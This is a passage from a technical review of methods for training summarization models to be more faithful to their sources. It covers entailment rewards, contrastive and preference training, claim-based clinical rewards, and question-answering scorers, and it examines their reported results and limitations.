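The classifier in the first column also supplied the reward, so a high score there mainly shows that training worked as intended. The Q² score, which was not used in training, rose by about 14 points. In the human ratings, which are the best evidence, attribution rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. This 29-point gain is almost as large as the classifier's 31-point gain. However, people judged far fewer summaries to be fully supported than the classifier did, and the classifier misses many of the remaining errors.

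Roit and colleagues report confidence intervals of about 5 to 6 points either way for attribution, which treat the 300 judgements of each system as independent. But three people judged each summary, and their judgements of the same summary are not independent. All three agreed on attribution in 60% of cases. If they had always agreed, the interval for the best model would be nearly 10 points either way. The gain with α = 0.1 is large enough to remain clear even with this wider interval, but the 12-point gain with α = 0.2 is less certain, and the filtered model's 4-point gain may be noise. The two RLEF models also differ in how randomly they sample words (a temperature of 1 with α = 0.1 and 0.3 with α = 0.2), so α alone may not explain the gap between them.

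ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points for the most faithful model. This is expected on XSum, because its references contain unsupported details that a faithful summarizer leaves out, though the same drop might be worrying on another dataset.

The gains in salience and conciseness are more surprising, because the reward measures neither. Roit and colleagues suggest that the qualities are correlated in human judgement. The summaries also became shorter and took more of their words from the article, which would help conciseness in particular. Almost all the summaries from every system were comprehensible, so the training did not make them hard to read.

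A much smaller policy of 220 million parameters also improved, though its training was less stable. With the weaker reward setting, it reached 38.3% attribution, compared with 28.3% for CLIFF, an earlier system trained to distinguish reference summaries from deliberately corrupted ones.

### Comparison with training on human preferences

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Roit and colleagues compared RLEF's summaries with published summaries from a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained this way on Reddit posts. They also tested both systems on CNN/Daily Mail without further training.

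| Test set and model | Entailed according to the classifier (%) | Q² score | ROUGE-1 | Average length (words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR, supervised | 94.1 | 74.3 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| TL;DR, RLEF | 99.4 | 77.6 | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| TL;DR, RLHF | 94.6 | 74.2 | 33.7 | 37.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, supervised | 92.5 | 69.5 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, RLEF | 95.0 | 71.1 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, RLHF | 91.5 | 70.4 | 32.5 | 32.7 |

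RLEF has the highest faithfulness scores on both datasets, but the comparison favours it. It was trained to maximise one of the two scores, and its model is nearly twice as large. The RLHF model was trained on people's overall preferences, which may favour longer, more informative summaries. No raters compared the two systems. The results support the narrower conclusion that training on human preferences about summaries did little to improve faithfulness as these scorers measure it. The supervised model was already close to the maximum score on this dataset, so there was also much less room for improvement than on XSum.

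### Why filtering gained less from the same classifier

Every summary in the filtered training set had passed the classifier, but only 74.5% of the trained model's summaries did. Likelihood training still doesn't measure whether the article supports a summary, and the filtered data contain none of the model's own mistakes. If the model tends to add job titles that the article never mentions, filtering the human summaries will not reveal this unless journalists make the same mistake.

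Reinforcement learning applies the classifier to the policy's own summaries, so it can penalize such a habit directly. The classifier continues to score new summaries as the policy changes. With 32 summaries per batch and 20,000 training steps, it scores up to 640,000 outputs. Filtering, by contrast, applies the classifier once to each of about 200,000 human summaries and uses only the yes-or-no result.

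The control-phrase model is trained on both accepted and rejected summaries. But it learns only what summaries with each label tend to look like, and its training never raises or lowers an output's probability according to that output's score. It scored slightly below the filtered model on the classifier and about the same on Q².

RLEF leads on the classifier's score partly because it was trained directly on that score. But it also did better in human ratings, with 56.6% attribution against 31.3% for filtering, so the advantage was real. Filtering takes far less compute and needs no sampling, so it may still be a sensible first step before reinforcement learning.

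### Contrastive reward learning

A summarizer can learn from scores on its own outputs without reinforcement learning. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, had a pretrained summarizer write several candidates for each article and ranked them with an automatic score. If $S_1$ is the best candidate, $S_2$ the next, and so on, the loss is

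$$L_{ctr} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j>i} \max\left(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j - i)\lambda\right)$$

where $f(S)$ is the log-probability that the summarizer gives to a candidate, adjusted for length. The loss is zero for a pair if the better candidate is already more probable by a sufficient margin, and the required margin grows with the distance between their ranks. Otherwise training pushes the two probabilities apart. The researchers added this to the likelihood loss with a weight of 100. Only the order of the candidates matters, so a score that is too confident does no harm as long as it ranks them correctly.

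The experiments used two scores to rank candidate summaries. DAE, an entailment method, checks each grammatical relation in the summary against the source and returns the score of the least supported one. BARTScore is the log-probability that a pretrained model assigns to the summary given the source. The control model was trained the same way, but with candidates ranked by ROUGE. Each model was trained on only 1,000 examples per dataset.

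| Dataset and ranking score | Summaries rated fully supported (%) | Relevance (1 to 5) | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE | 76 | 4.17 | 45.75 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, BARTScore | 99 | 3.96 | 41.07 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DAE | 99 | 4.04 | 42.20 |
| XSum, ROUGE | 38 | 3.25 | 47.28 |
| XSum, BARTScore | 51 | 3.50 | 41.85 |
| XSum, DAE | 50 | 3.29 | 44.38 |

The human ratings cover 100 CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 200 XSum summaries. A gain of 12 or 13 points on XSum from 1,000 examples is substantial, though a single expert seems to have done the rating. The control model also uses ranking by ROUGE, not just plain supervised training. This ranking may encourage unsupported details when the references contain them, which would enlarge the gap.

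The near-perfect result on CNN/Daily Mail needs more caution because a summarizer could reach 99% by copying whole sentences, and the evaluation did not measure copying. Ranking by BARTScore also raised the DAE score from 36.3 to 88.9, almost as much as ranking by DAE itself did (89.5). Either the two scores detect the same errors, or they both favour the same easy strategy. On XSum, the effects were more specific to each score.

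### Claim-level rewards since 2025

Recent work has moved from single news sentences to longer documents, many of them clinical, and from purpose-built classifiers to large language models that check individual claims. The training algorithm has also changed, to *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy generates several outputs for the same source and the group's average reward is the baseline, so training doesn't need a value network or the extra most-probable summary that the self-critical update requires.

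Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to turn a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a clinical note. Their reward takes four steps:

1. Before training, GPT-4o extracts short factual claims from the conversation, and the researchers store them.
2. The policy writes three notes for the conversation, and GPT-4o extracts the claims in each.
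3. An entailment check gives two figures for each note. *Precision* is the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails, and *recall* is the share of the conversation's claims that the note entails.
4. The reward is ten times the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1.

If the three notes have F1 scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, their rewards are 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0. The average reward is 7.5, so training makes the third note more probable and the first less probable.

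Checking entailment in both directions removes much of the incentive to delete doubtful claims. A note with perfect precision that covers only 30% of the conversation's claims gets an F1 of 0.46. In one version of the system, the researchers set the reward to zero for any note with an F1 below 0.6, including this one. That version reached nearly the same scores after two passes through the data instead of three.

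On the main test set, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. The share of unsupported claims therefore fell by about a third, from 15.6% to 10.1%. On ACI-Bench, a dataset not used in training, precision rose less, from 0.886 to 0.908, and recall rose from 0.652 to 0.697.

The same GPT-4o procedure supplied both the reward and these test scores, so an outside check is important. The researchers asked GPT-5 to compare notes from before and after training on ACI-Bench. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity. For factuality, it preferred each set about equally often, although it counted fewer hallucinated statements after training. No clinicians rated the notes. The evidence is therefore stronger for better coverage than for better faithfulness.

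*ASCRIBE* (2026) follows this design for clinical notes in Thai. It also uses GRPO, but it rewards completeness and factual grounding separately and adds three more rewards, for atomic facts, clinical significance and note format.

Other recent summarizers are trained with grounding rewards that don't check entailment. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a meeting summarizer whose reward compares the named entities in the summary with those in the source. This takes less computation than checking entailment, but a summary can name the right people and still misreport what they decided. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to keep a running summary of a long interaction and rewards it partly for mutual information, a statistical measure of how much the summary reveals about the text it condenses.

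### Preference pairs built with scorers

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use the scorer only to decide which of two summaries is better. They then apply *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on a preferred summary $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ with the loss

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

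Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ sets how closely the policy stays to it. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the rejected summary to the preferred one, compared with $\pi_{ref}$. As in contrastive reward learning, the researchers can score all the summaries in advance.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) require two scorers to agree because individual scorers are unreliable. They generate two similar summaries of an article and score both with SummaC-Conv and with SBERTScore, which compares the meaning of sentences in the summary and the source. If the scorers disagree about which summary is better, they discard the pair. This removed between 27% and 37% of the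 pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

The table gives scores from AlignScore, a third scorer not used to choose the pairs. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the new XSum summaries to the starting model's when it judged overall quality on 500 articles.

| Model | XSum, before → after | TL;DR, before → after | Preferred over the starting model, XSum (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
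| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 | 39.0 |

With pairs taken from the two most probable summaries, BART scored 86.6 on XSum when pairs on which SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore disagreed were discarded, and 78.5 when they were kept. It scored 79.7 when SummaC-Conv alone chose the winner and 71.4 when SBERTScore alone did. For the two newer models, training on a single scorer sometimes lowered AlignScore below its starting value.

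The quality judgements are less favourable. For three of the four models, GPT-4o mini chose the original summaries in most cases, and its explanations suggest that the originals contained more detail. Ye and colleagues found that their model's summaries left out some details, which reduces the risk of error. They consider this trade-off acceptable, but without human ratings it is hard to tell how much of the AlignScore gain comes from correcting claims rather than making fewer of them.

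Ye and colleagues also tried using scores directly as a reinforcement-learning reward. They report that the policy often lost its ability to summarize unless both the policy and the scorer were large, which made training extremely expensive. This fits the instability that Roit and colleagues saw in their smallest model. The two groups' results on human preferences also agree. Ye and colleagues found that RLHF lowered AlignScore on TL;DR for all three models they tested, by 11.8 points for BART.

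In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn hospital records into discharge instructions for patients, and clinicians evaluated the results. A detector flags unsupported content in a first draft, and the model revises the draft. DPO then uses the original as the rejected summary and the revision as the preferred one. The most successful detector, MedCat, matches the medical concepts in the summary with those in the record.

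Annotators who did not know which model had written each summary counted 29 hallucinations from Llama 3.1 before DPO and 15 afterwards. They counted 57 after supervised training on instructions written by clinicians, which matches the finding on XSum that human references can teach a model to add unsupported material. Using a detector to revise the summaries, without training the model, left 22. Ratings for coherence and relevance rose after DPO and fluency stayed the same, so greater caution did not obviously reduce quality.

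Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions of the record stayed at 8. These counts are small, but they suggest that the trained model learned mainly to stop adding information that wasn't in the record. Seethakantha and colleagues note that the method inherits the detector's mistakes, both the errors it misses and the correct statements it flags.

A large language model can also choose the preferred summary directly. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes a system that summarizes recorded speech and learns first from a larger teacher model. After that stage, its summaries contained repetitive phrases and hallucinations that the teacher still scored highly. In a final DPO stage, GPT-4.1 chose between two summaries of each recording, and the researchers discarded cases where it had no clear preference.

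The pairs can also be made without a scorer. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) inserted errors into correct summaries, so they knew in advance which version was worse. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and compared DPO with supervised training. On their faithfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, DPO raised the smallest model from 0.73 to 0.77 and the next from 0.84 to 0.86. The two largest, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, stayed at 0.93 and 0.96. The type of error also mattered. When the rejected summaries contained only altered names and figures, the smallest model scored 0.71, slightly worse than with supervised training alone.

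Ye and colleagues also got small gains for models that started out more faithful, and Seethakantha and colleagues counted only two fewer hallucinations (15 to 13) for a Gemma 3 model that made relatively few to begin with. The errors that remain in such models may be too rare to provide much training signal, or automatic scorers may be unable to recognize them. These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

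## Question answering as a reward

A QA-based score replaces the entailment judgement with a short reading test. If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a scorer called QAGS on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Pick about ten phrases from the summary, all named entities or noun phrases, to serve as answers.
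2. Have a language model write ten questions for each phrase. Discard duplicates and questions that the answering model finds unanswerable, and keep the 20 most probable.
3. Have a question-answering model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. It either copies a stretch of text or reports that there is no answer.
4. Measure how many words the two answers share, and average over the questions.

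The overlap measure is the F1 score for words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in both answers}}{\text{words in the first answer} + \text{words in the second answer}}$$

Wang and colleagues give the example of an article about a knife attack in London and a summary that gets most of the details wrong. The formula gives the overlaps in the last column if the word "a" is ignored.

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Overlap |
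| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0.00 |

The average is 0.375, and the table makes the errors easy to see. But the wrong first name gets half credit because the surname matches, and invented first names are a typical error on XSum. As with sentence scores, averaging also lets a policy raise its score by adding material, here phrases that produce easy questions.

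Other scorers change one or two of these steps. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) skips the first reading. It masks a phrase in a summary sentence, turns the rest into a question, and treats the masked phrase as the correct answer, so the answering model reads only the source. Q² (2021), a scorer for dialogue replies based on a given text, uses an NLI classifier to compare the answers, which can match two wordings of the same answer. *QAFactEval* (2021) describes another way to handle different wordings, a trained model that rates the similarity of two answers from 1 to 5. A question the source cannot answer scores 0.

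### Two directions of questioning

All these scorers take their questions from the summary and look for the answers in the source. This tests faithfulness, because an invented detail can become a question that the source doesn't answer. Other scorers take their questions from the source or the reference summary, and the answering model reads only the generated summary. This tests *content coverage*, which is how much of the important information the summary contains (as distinct from coverage in the sense of copied words). APES (2019), for example, masks each named entity in the reference summary and checks whether a model can recover it from the generated summary.

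Suppose the source is "The Harlow museum closed on Monday after a fire and will reopen in June." Two questions from it are "When did the museum close?" and "When will the museum reopen?" Consider three summaries:

- **A:** "The Harlow museum closed on Monday after a fire that injured two guards and will reopen in June."
- **B:** "The Harlow museum will reopen in June."
- **C:** "The Harlow museum closed on Monday and will reopen in June."

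Summary A contains the correct answers to both source questions, so its content coverage is perfect despite the invented injuries. To test its faithfulness, we take two questions from the summary, "When will the museum reopen?" and "Whom did the fire injure?" The source contains an answer only to the first. Summary B yields "When will the museum reopen?" and "What will reopen in June?" The source gives the same answers as B to both, but B omits when the museum closed. Summary C yields the same two questions as the source.

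| Summary | Questions from the source | Questions from the summary | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (adds an invention) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B (leaves out the closure) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A reward based only on source questions does not penalize the invented injuries in A, and one based only on summary questions does not penalize B for omitting the closure. QuestEval (2021) scores both directions and combines them with a harmonic mean. A policy trained on this score would earn more reward by deleting the injuries from A or adding the closure to B. The combined score still treats inventions and omissions as equally bad, though for many uses inventions are worse.

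### Rewards for covering the content

Most of the reinforcement-learning experiments rewarded content coverage, and so they provide little direct evidence about hallucination.

Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, trained a policy to summarize CNN articles by marking each word as in or out of the summary. The questions used for the reward are sentences from the human summary with one word removed from each, as in "The first vials of an ____ vaccine should land in Liberia Friday". The main part of the reward is the average log-probability that an answering model assigns to the missing words given the selected text. Other terms reward two-word sequences shared with the human summary and penalize choppy selections and the wrong length.

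The method reached a ROUGE-1 of 31.7, compared with 29.9 for a well-known abstractive system. Using more than one question per article did not improve ROUGE-2 (which counts two-word sequences). It stayed between 10.8 and 11.2 with one to five questions. Arumae and Liu suspect that the texts were too short for extra questions to matter, since the policy received only the first 100 words of each article.

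Their second system, from *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), reads 400 words and selects phrases of up to five words. On CNN articles, a purely supervised version scored 16.4 ROUGE-1, and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 27.4. But the reward also included direct word overlap with the human summary, and terms for fluency and length. No version left out only the questions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from them.

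A separate test gives reason to doubt that every question was useful. Arumae and Liu measured how often the answering model got the missing word right when it read nothing, the full article, or only the article words that also appear in the human summary.

| Missing word | Correct with no text (%) | Correct with the full article (%) | Correct with the shared words (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entity | 15.8 | 46.3 | 54.0 |
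| Subject or object | 24.4 | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| Root of the sentence, often the main verb | 34.9 | 35.7 | 44.9 |

The model could guess a missing main verb from the rest of the sentence about as well as it could with the whole article, so a reward based on such a question depends only weakly on the summary. Questions about named entities make the reward depend much more on the summary, because the model rarely guesses the answer without the text.

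Human readers answered fill-in-the-blank questions using different summaries. They were right 62.3% of the time with summaries from the policy trained on entity questions, 53.7% with those from the supervised version, 52.3% with those from the abstractive system, and 87.3% with human summaries. The ranking is encouraging, but each kind of summary covered only about 20 articles, and the questions had the same format as those in the reward.

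Arumae and Liu chose extraction because they expected copied text to remain faithful. That expectation is safe for whole sentences but less so for phrases. Durmus and colleagues cite a summary sentence stating that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898". All its words come from the article, but that is the date she was born.

### Training on answer confidence

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, applied the idea to summaries written in the model's own words. They made questions by masking named entities, as in APES, but drew the questions from either the reference summary or the source article. Questions drawn from the article remove the need for a reference summary. They used two scores: the word overlap between the retrieved answer and the correct one, and the *answer confidence*, the probability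 that the answering model assigns to the correct answer.

They checked the scores against existing human ratings of summaries for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Score | Correlation with readability | Correlation with relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Answer overlap, questions from the reference | 0.14 | 0.19 |
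| Answer confidence, questions from the reference | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Answer overlap, questions from the article | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Answer confidence, questions from the article | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Answer confidence with article questions did best on both qualities. It may do better than overlap because it is graded, whereas a retrieved answer is often either right or wrong. But a correlation of 0.31 is weak, and these raters did not judge faithfulness.

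Scialom and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of scores to the ratings, with the geometric mean of readability and relevance as the target. The best combination became the reward:

$$r = 0.8576\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.274\,\text{QA}_{conf} + 0.6413\,\text{QA}_{F1}$$

Both QA scores here use questions from the article. The self-critical update trained the policy, a small recurrent network that could copy words. The loss weighted the reward and likelihood training equally, whereas Paulus and colleagues had given their ROUGE reward a weight of 0.9984.

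Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 new articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Answer confidence | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| All three scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| All three scores, fitted weights | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
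| Fitted weights, plus unlabelled test articles | 37.96 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human references | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The ROUGE reward produced the best ROUGE score, but its summaries were nearly unreadable, often beginning sensibly and then becoming nonsense. With the fitted reward, relevance rose by a modest but statistically significant 0.39 points, while readability hardly changed.

Under the fitted formula, the equal-weights model's summaries average 136.43 and those of the model trained on that formula average 136.40, but people rated the equal-weights summaries a full point lower for readability. Although the formula could predict some of the differences between the older summaries it was fitted to, it missed this large difference between the two models.

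Relevance was highest when the training data also included the test articles, without their reference summaries. For these articles, the policy's only reward was the two QA scores. Using the test articles this way is reasonable if the documents to be summarized are known in advance, but it doesn't show how the model would do on new ones. With articles from the validation set instead, relevance was almost as high at 6.75, but readability fell to 6.40.

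None of these ratings shows whether the policy invented less. The questions come from the article, so the reward does not directly penalize an invention like the injured guards in summary A.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020) describes ASGARD, a system whose reward measures how well a model can use the summary to answer multiple-choice fill-in-the-blank questions. Because the options are fixed, the model can identify the right answer even if the summary words it differently. The researchers also designed the questions to capture how entities interact, so a summary that lists the right names without conveying who did what to whom is less likely to score well.

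Gunasekara and colleagues (2021), in *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization*, rewarded question answering in both directions but compared the generated summary with the reference. Questions from the generated summary can reveal content that the reference lacks, but the reward has the same weaknesses as an entailment score with the reference as its premise.

### Training on faithfulness questions

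Computing time is a practical obstacle to training on questions from the summary. Nan, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, estimated that running QAGS on six sampled summaries for each of the 287,112 CNN/Daily Mail training articles would take 584 days on one graphics processor.

Their cheaper scorer, QUALS, uses a single language model in place of the separate tools for picking answers, writing questions and answering them. The model reads the summary and generates 60 question-answer pairs. QUALS keeps the pairs whose answer appears in the summary and, for each distinct answer, only the most probable pair. It then computes how probable the same pair would be if the model had read the source instead:

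$$\text{QUALS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(LL_{doc}(q_i, a_i) - LL_{summ}(q_i, a_i)\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of pairs, and *LL* is the average log-probability per token of question $q_i$ and answer $a_i$, given the document or the summary. The subtraction corrects for oddly worded questions, which are improbable whichever text the model is given.

One summary of an article about an AirAsia crash gave the flight number as 4U 9525. The article gave no flight number, and 4U 9525 was a Germanwings flight that crashed in the Alps. That number appeared in several of the summarizer's training examples. QUALS gave the question-answer pair about the flight's name a score of −2.615, and the pair about the airline, which the summary got right, a score of −0.054. QUALS does not compare answers word by word, so a paraphrase need not count as a mismatch.

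Scoring the whole CNN/Daily Mail training set took 66 hours on four processors. Nan and colleagues first tried ordinary policy-gradient training, starting from a supervised summarizer. After a few hundred updates, its summaries were unintelligible, and the scorer could no longer generate meaningful questions from them. Nan and colleagues don't describe a KL penalty like the one in RLEF, and the lack of one may be part of the reason.

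They turned to contrastive training instead. For each article, they sampled six summaries and kept the one with the lowest QUALS score. They then selected articles where this summary was among the worst in the dataset and the human reference was among the best. Training raises the probability of the reference, $y^+$, and lowers that of the bad sample, $y^-$:

$$L = -\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log\left(1 - p(y^- \mid x)\right)$$

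Here a person wrote one summary in every pair, whereas Chern and colleagues later ranked several generated candidates. The selection kept only 6,492 of XSum's 203,540 training articles and 48,809 of those in CNN/Daily Mail.

The table shows how training changed the scores. FactCC is a classifier in the entailment family, trained on artificially corrupted sentences. The positive-only version learned from the selected references but not the bad samples, and the ROUGE version used ROUGE to choose the pairs.

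| Training | XSum, QAGS | XSum, FactCC | CNN/Daily Mail, QAGS | CNN/Daily Mail, FactCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 29.77 | 23.64 | 82.84 | 68.33 |
| Contrastive, ROUGE | 28.47 | 23.76 | 79.28 | 63.50 |
| Positive-only, QUALS | 31.92 | 22.68 | 83.84 | 69.40 |
| Contrastive, QUALS | 34.36 | 22.42 | 84.75 | 72.83 |

QAGS scores rose on both datasets but fell when the pairs were chosen by ROUGE score, so contrastive training alone doesn't explain the gain. About half of the gain came from training on well-supported references, and the rest appeared only when the model also learned from its own bad summaries. This fits Roit and colleagues' finding that scoring a policy's own outputs works better than filtering the references.

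QAGS is not a fully independent check, because QUALS was designed to approximate it. FactCC scores also rose on CNN/Daily Mail but fell slightly on XSum. Nan and colleagues argue that FactCC is unreliable on XSum because it classifies only 21% of the human-written reference summaries as faithful. That figure may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because human annotators judged only slightly more of the references faithful, though these may not be the same ones that FactCC accepts.

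Human judgement is therefore the better evidence. Annotators compared the new summaries with the supervised model's on 100 articles from each dataset.

| Dataset and quality | New summary better | New summary worse | Equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum, factual consistency | 18 | 9 | 73 |
| XSum, informativeness | 22 | 9 | 69 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, factual consistency | 18 | 7 | 75 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, informativeness | 42 | 22 | 36 |

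If the two models were equally faithful, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, so the XSum result is weak evidence on its own. The combined split across both datasets is 36 to 16, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The gain in informativeness is evidence that the model did not just say less. Nan and colleagues did not measure copying.

Some of the new model's corrections are impressive. The supervised model attributed a "chink in his armour" to Anthony Joshua, but the article used the phrase for his opponent, Wladimir Klitschko, whom the new model correctly named. Another supervised summary reported more than 700,000 leaked government emails and passwords where the article had 705. The new summary had "more than 705", which fixes the large error, but "more than" is still wrong, and no question was likely to target that phrase.

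### Accuracy compared with entailment

When QAGS and FEQA appeared, they looked clearly better than entailment. On the sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues, QAGS ranked the correct sentence higher 72.1% of the time, compared with 70.0% for FactCC and 67.6% for the best general-purpose entailment classifier. Durmus and colleagues found a wider gap on summary sentences that were not copied directly from the source. FEQA's correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was 0.32 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.26 on XSum, while an entailment classifier's was 0.03 and −0.06, no better than chance.

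This lead arose mostly because the classifiers at the time were weak. By 2022, the best entailment scorers slightly outperformed Q² in the *TRUE* comparison. Averaging their scores with Q² worked much better than using any of them alone, so the methods evidently make different mistakes. Adding a QA score to an entailment score can therefore help even when the QA score is no more accurate.

Heavily reworded summaries are difficult for both methods. QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On XSum its correlation was only 0.17, even though Wang and colleagues had made the task easier by putting the reference sentence back into the article so that it supported details such as first names.

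### Errors that add up

A QA score can fail at several steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin the comparison. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions and answers from QAGS on XSum summaries and found these faults:

| Fault | Share of questions (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The question makes no sense | 8.75 |
| The summary doesn't answer the question | 3.00 |
| The model answers wrongly from the summary | 1.75 |
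| The model answers wrongly from the article | 32.50 |
| Both answers are right but share too few words | 8.00 |

These faults affect between a third and just over half of the questions, depending on how much they overlap. Another 8.25% had no answer in the article, usually because the summary contained a hallucination. The method is meant to find these unanswerable questions, but the faulty ones far outnumber them.

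The effect can be large for a single summary. One article reports that scientists used DNA from mummified ibises to study whether ancient Egyptians had domesticated the birds, and the summary conveys this fairly well. Wang and colleagues show four questions for this example, and the answers from the article and the summary match on only one. For "Where were the birds found?", the answer from the article is "six separate catacombs" and the answer from the summary is "ancient Egypt". Both are right, but they share no words. On these four questions, the summary would score 0.25, less than the badly wrong account of the London attack.

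Durmus and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 FEQA questions. About 94% of the questions were sound, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. In 16% of cases, scoring by word overlap penalized correct answers, such as "Donald Trump" compared with a longer version that included his title. *QAFactEval* describes the same problem for question generation, where a confusing question can lower a faithful summary's score.

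Averaging over many questions reduces this noise but takes more time. On CNN/Daily Mail, the correlation for QAGS was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. Replacing the answering model with one that scored eight points higher on a standard reading test lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.55 to 0.51.

These error rates come from 2020 models, and current language models would surely misread far fewer articles. An entailment scorer also makes mistakes, but it has fewer chances to make them because it makes only one judgement per pair of texts.

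### Finding the wrong words

A second advantage of QA scores, in principle, is that mismatched answers point to particular words, while an entailment classifier returns one number for a sentence. Huang and colleagues consider QA scores easier to interpret for this reason. A reward that could identify the wrong words would also help in training, since the self-critical update cannot single them out.

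QAGS can detect an error but locate it in the wrong place, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. A rugby report says that Ryan Hall "was sent to the sin-bin for the first time in his career", but the summary says he was sent to "Leeds Rhino". QAGS generates the question "Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time?", which the summary answers with "Ryan Hall" and the article doesn't answer. The mismatch correctly reveals an error, but it falls on "Ryan Hall", which is the correct name, while the actual error, "Leeds Rhino", is in the question.

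This can happen whenever a question repeats an invented detail from the summary. A better answering model would not solve it, since "no answer" is the right response to a question with a false premise. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) concludes from a systematic study that QA scores are extremely poor at locating errors. The researchers also ran a human study to test whether human-quality questions would fix the problem, and found fundamental faults in the approach that stronger models alone would not remove.

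Their tests covered English news summaries, and few datasets mark errors word by word. The finding also concerns only how well the scorers locate errors. A scorer that puts the error on the wrong word can still rank a faithful summary above an unfaithful one, which is all that Nan and colleagues needed for training. But the main reason to prefer QA scores for word-level rewards is much weaker than it first appeared.

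### Cost

At the speeds Laban and colleagues measured, scoring a training run as long as that of Roit and colleagues would take one processor about 25 hours with SummaC and 13 to 22 days with the QA scorers.

Nan and colleagues' version of QAGS was slower still, at about two summaries a minute, because it used a large answering model and around 30 questions per summary. QUALS scored about 113 a minute on the same processor. That is fast enough for training, but it does not mean QUALS needs less compute than a sentence-level entailment scorer.

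### From questions to claims

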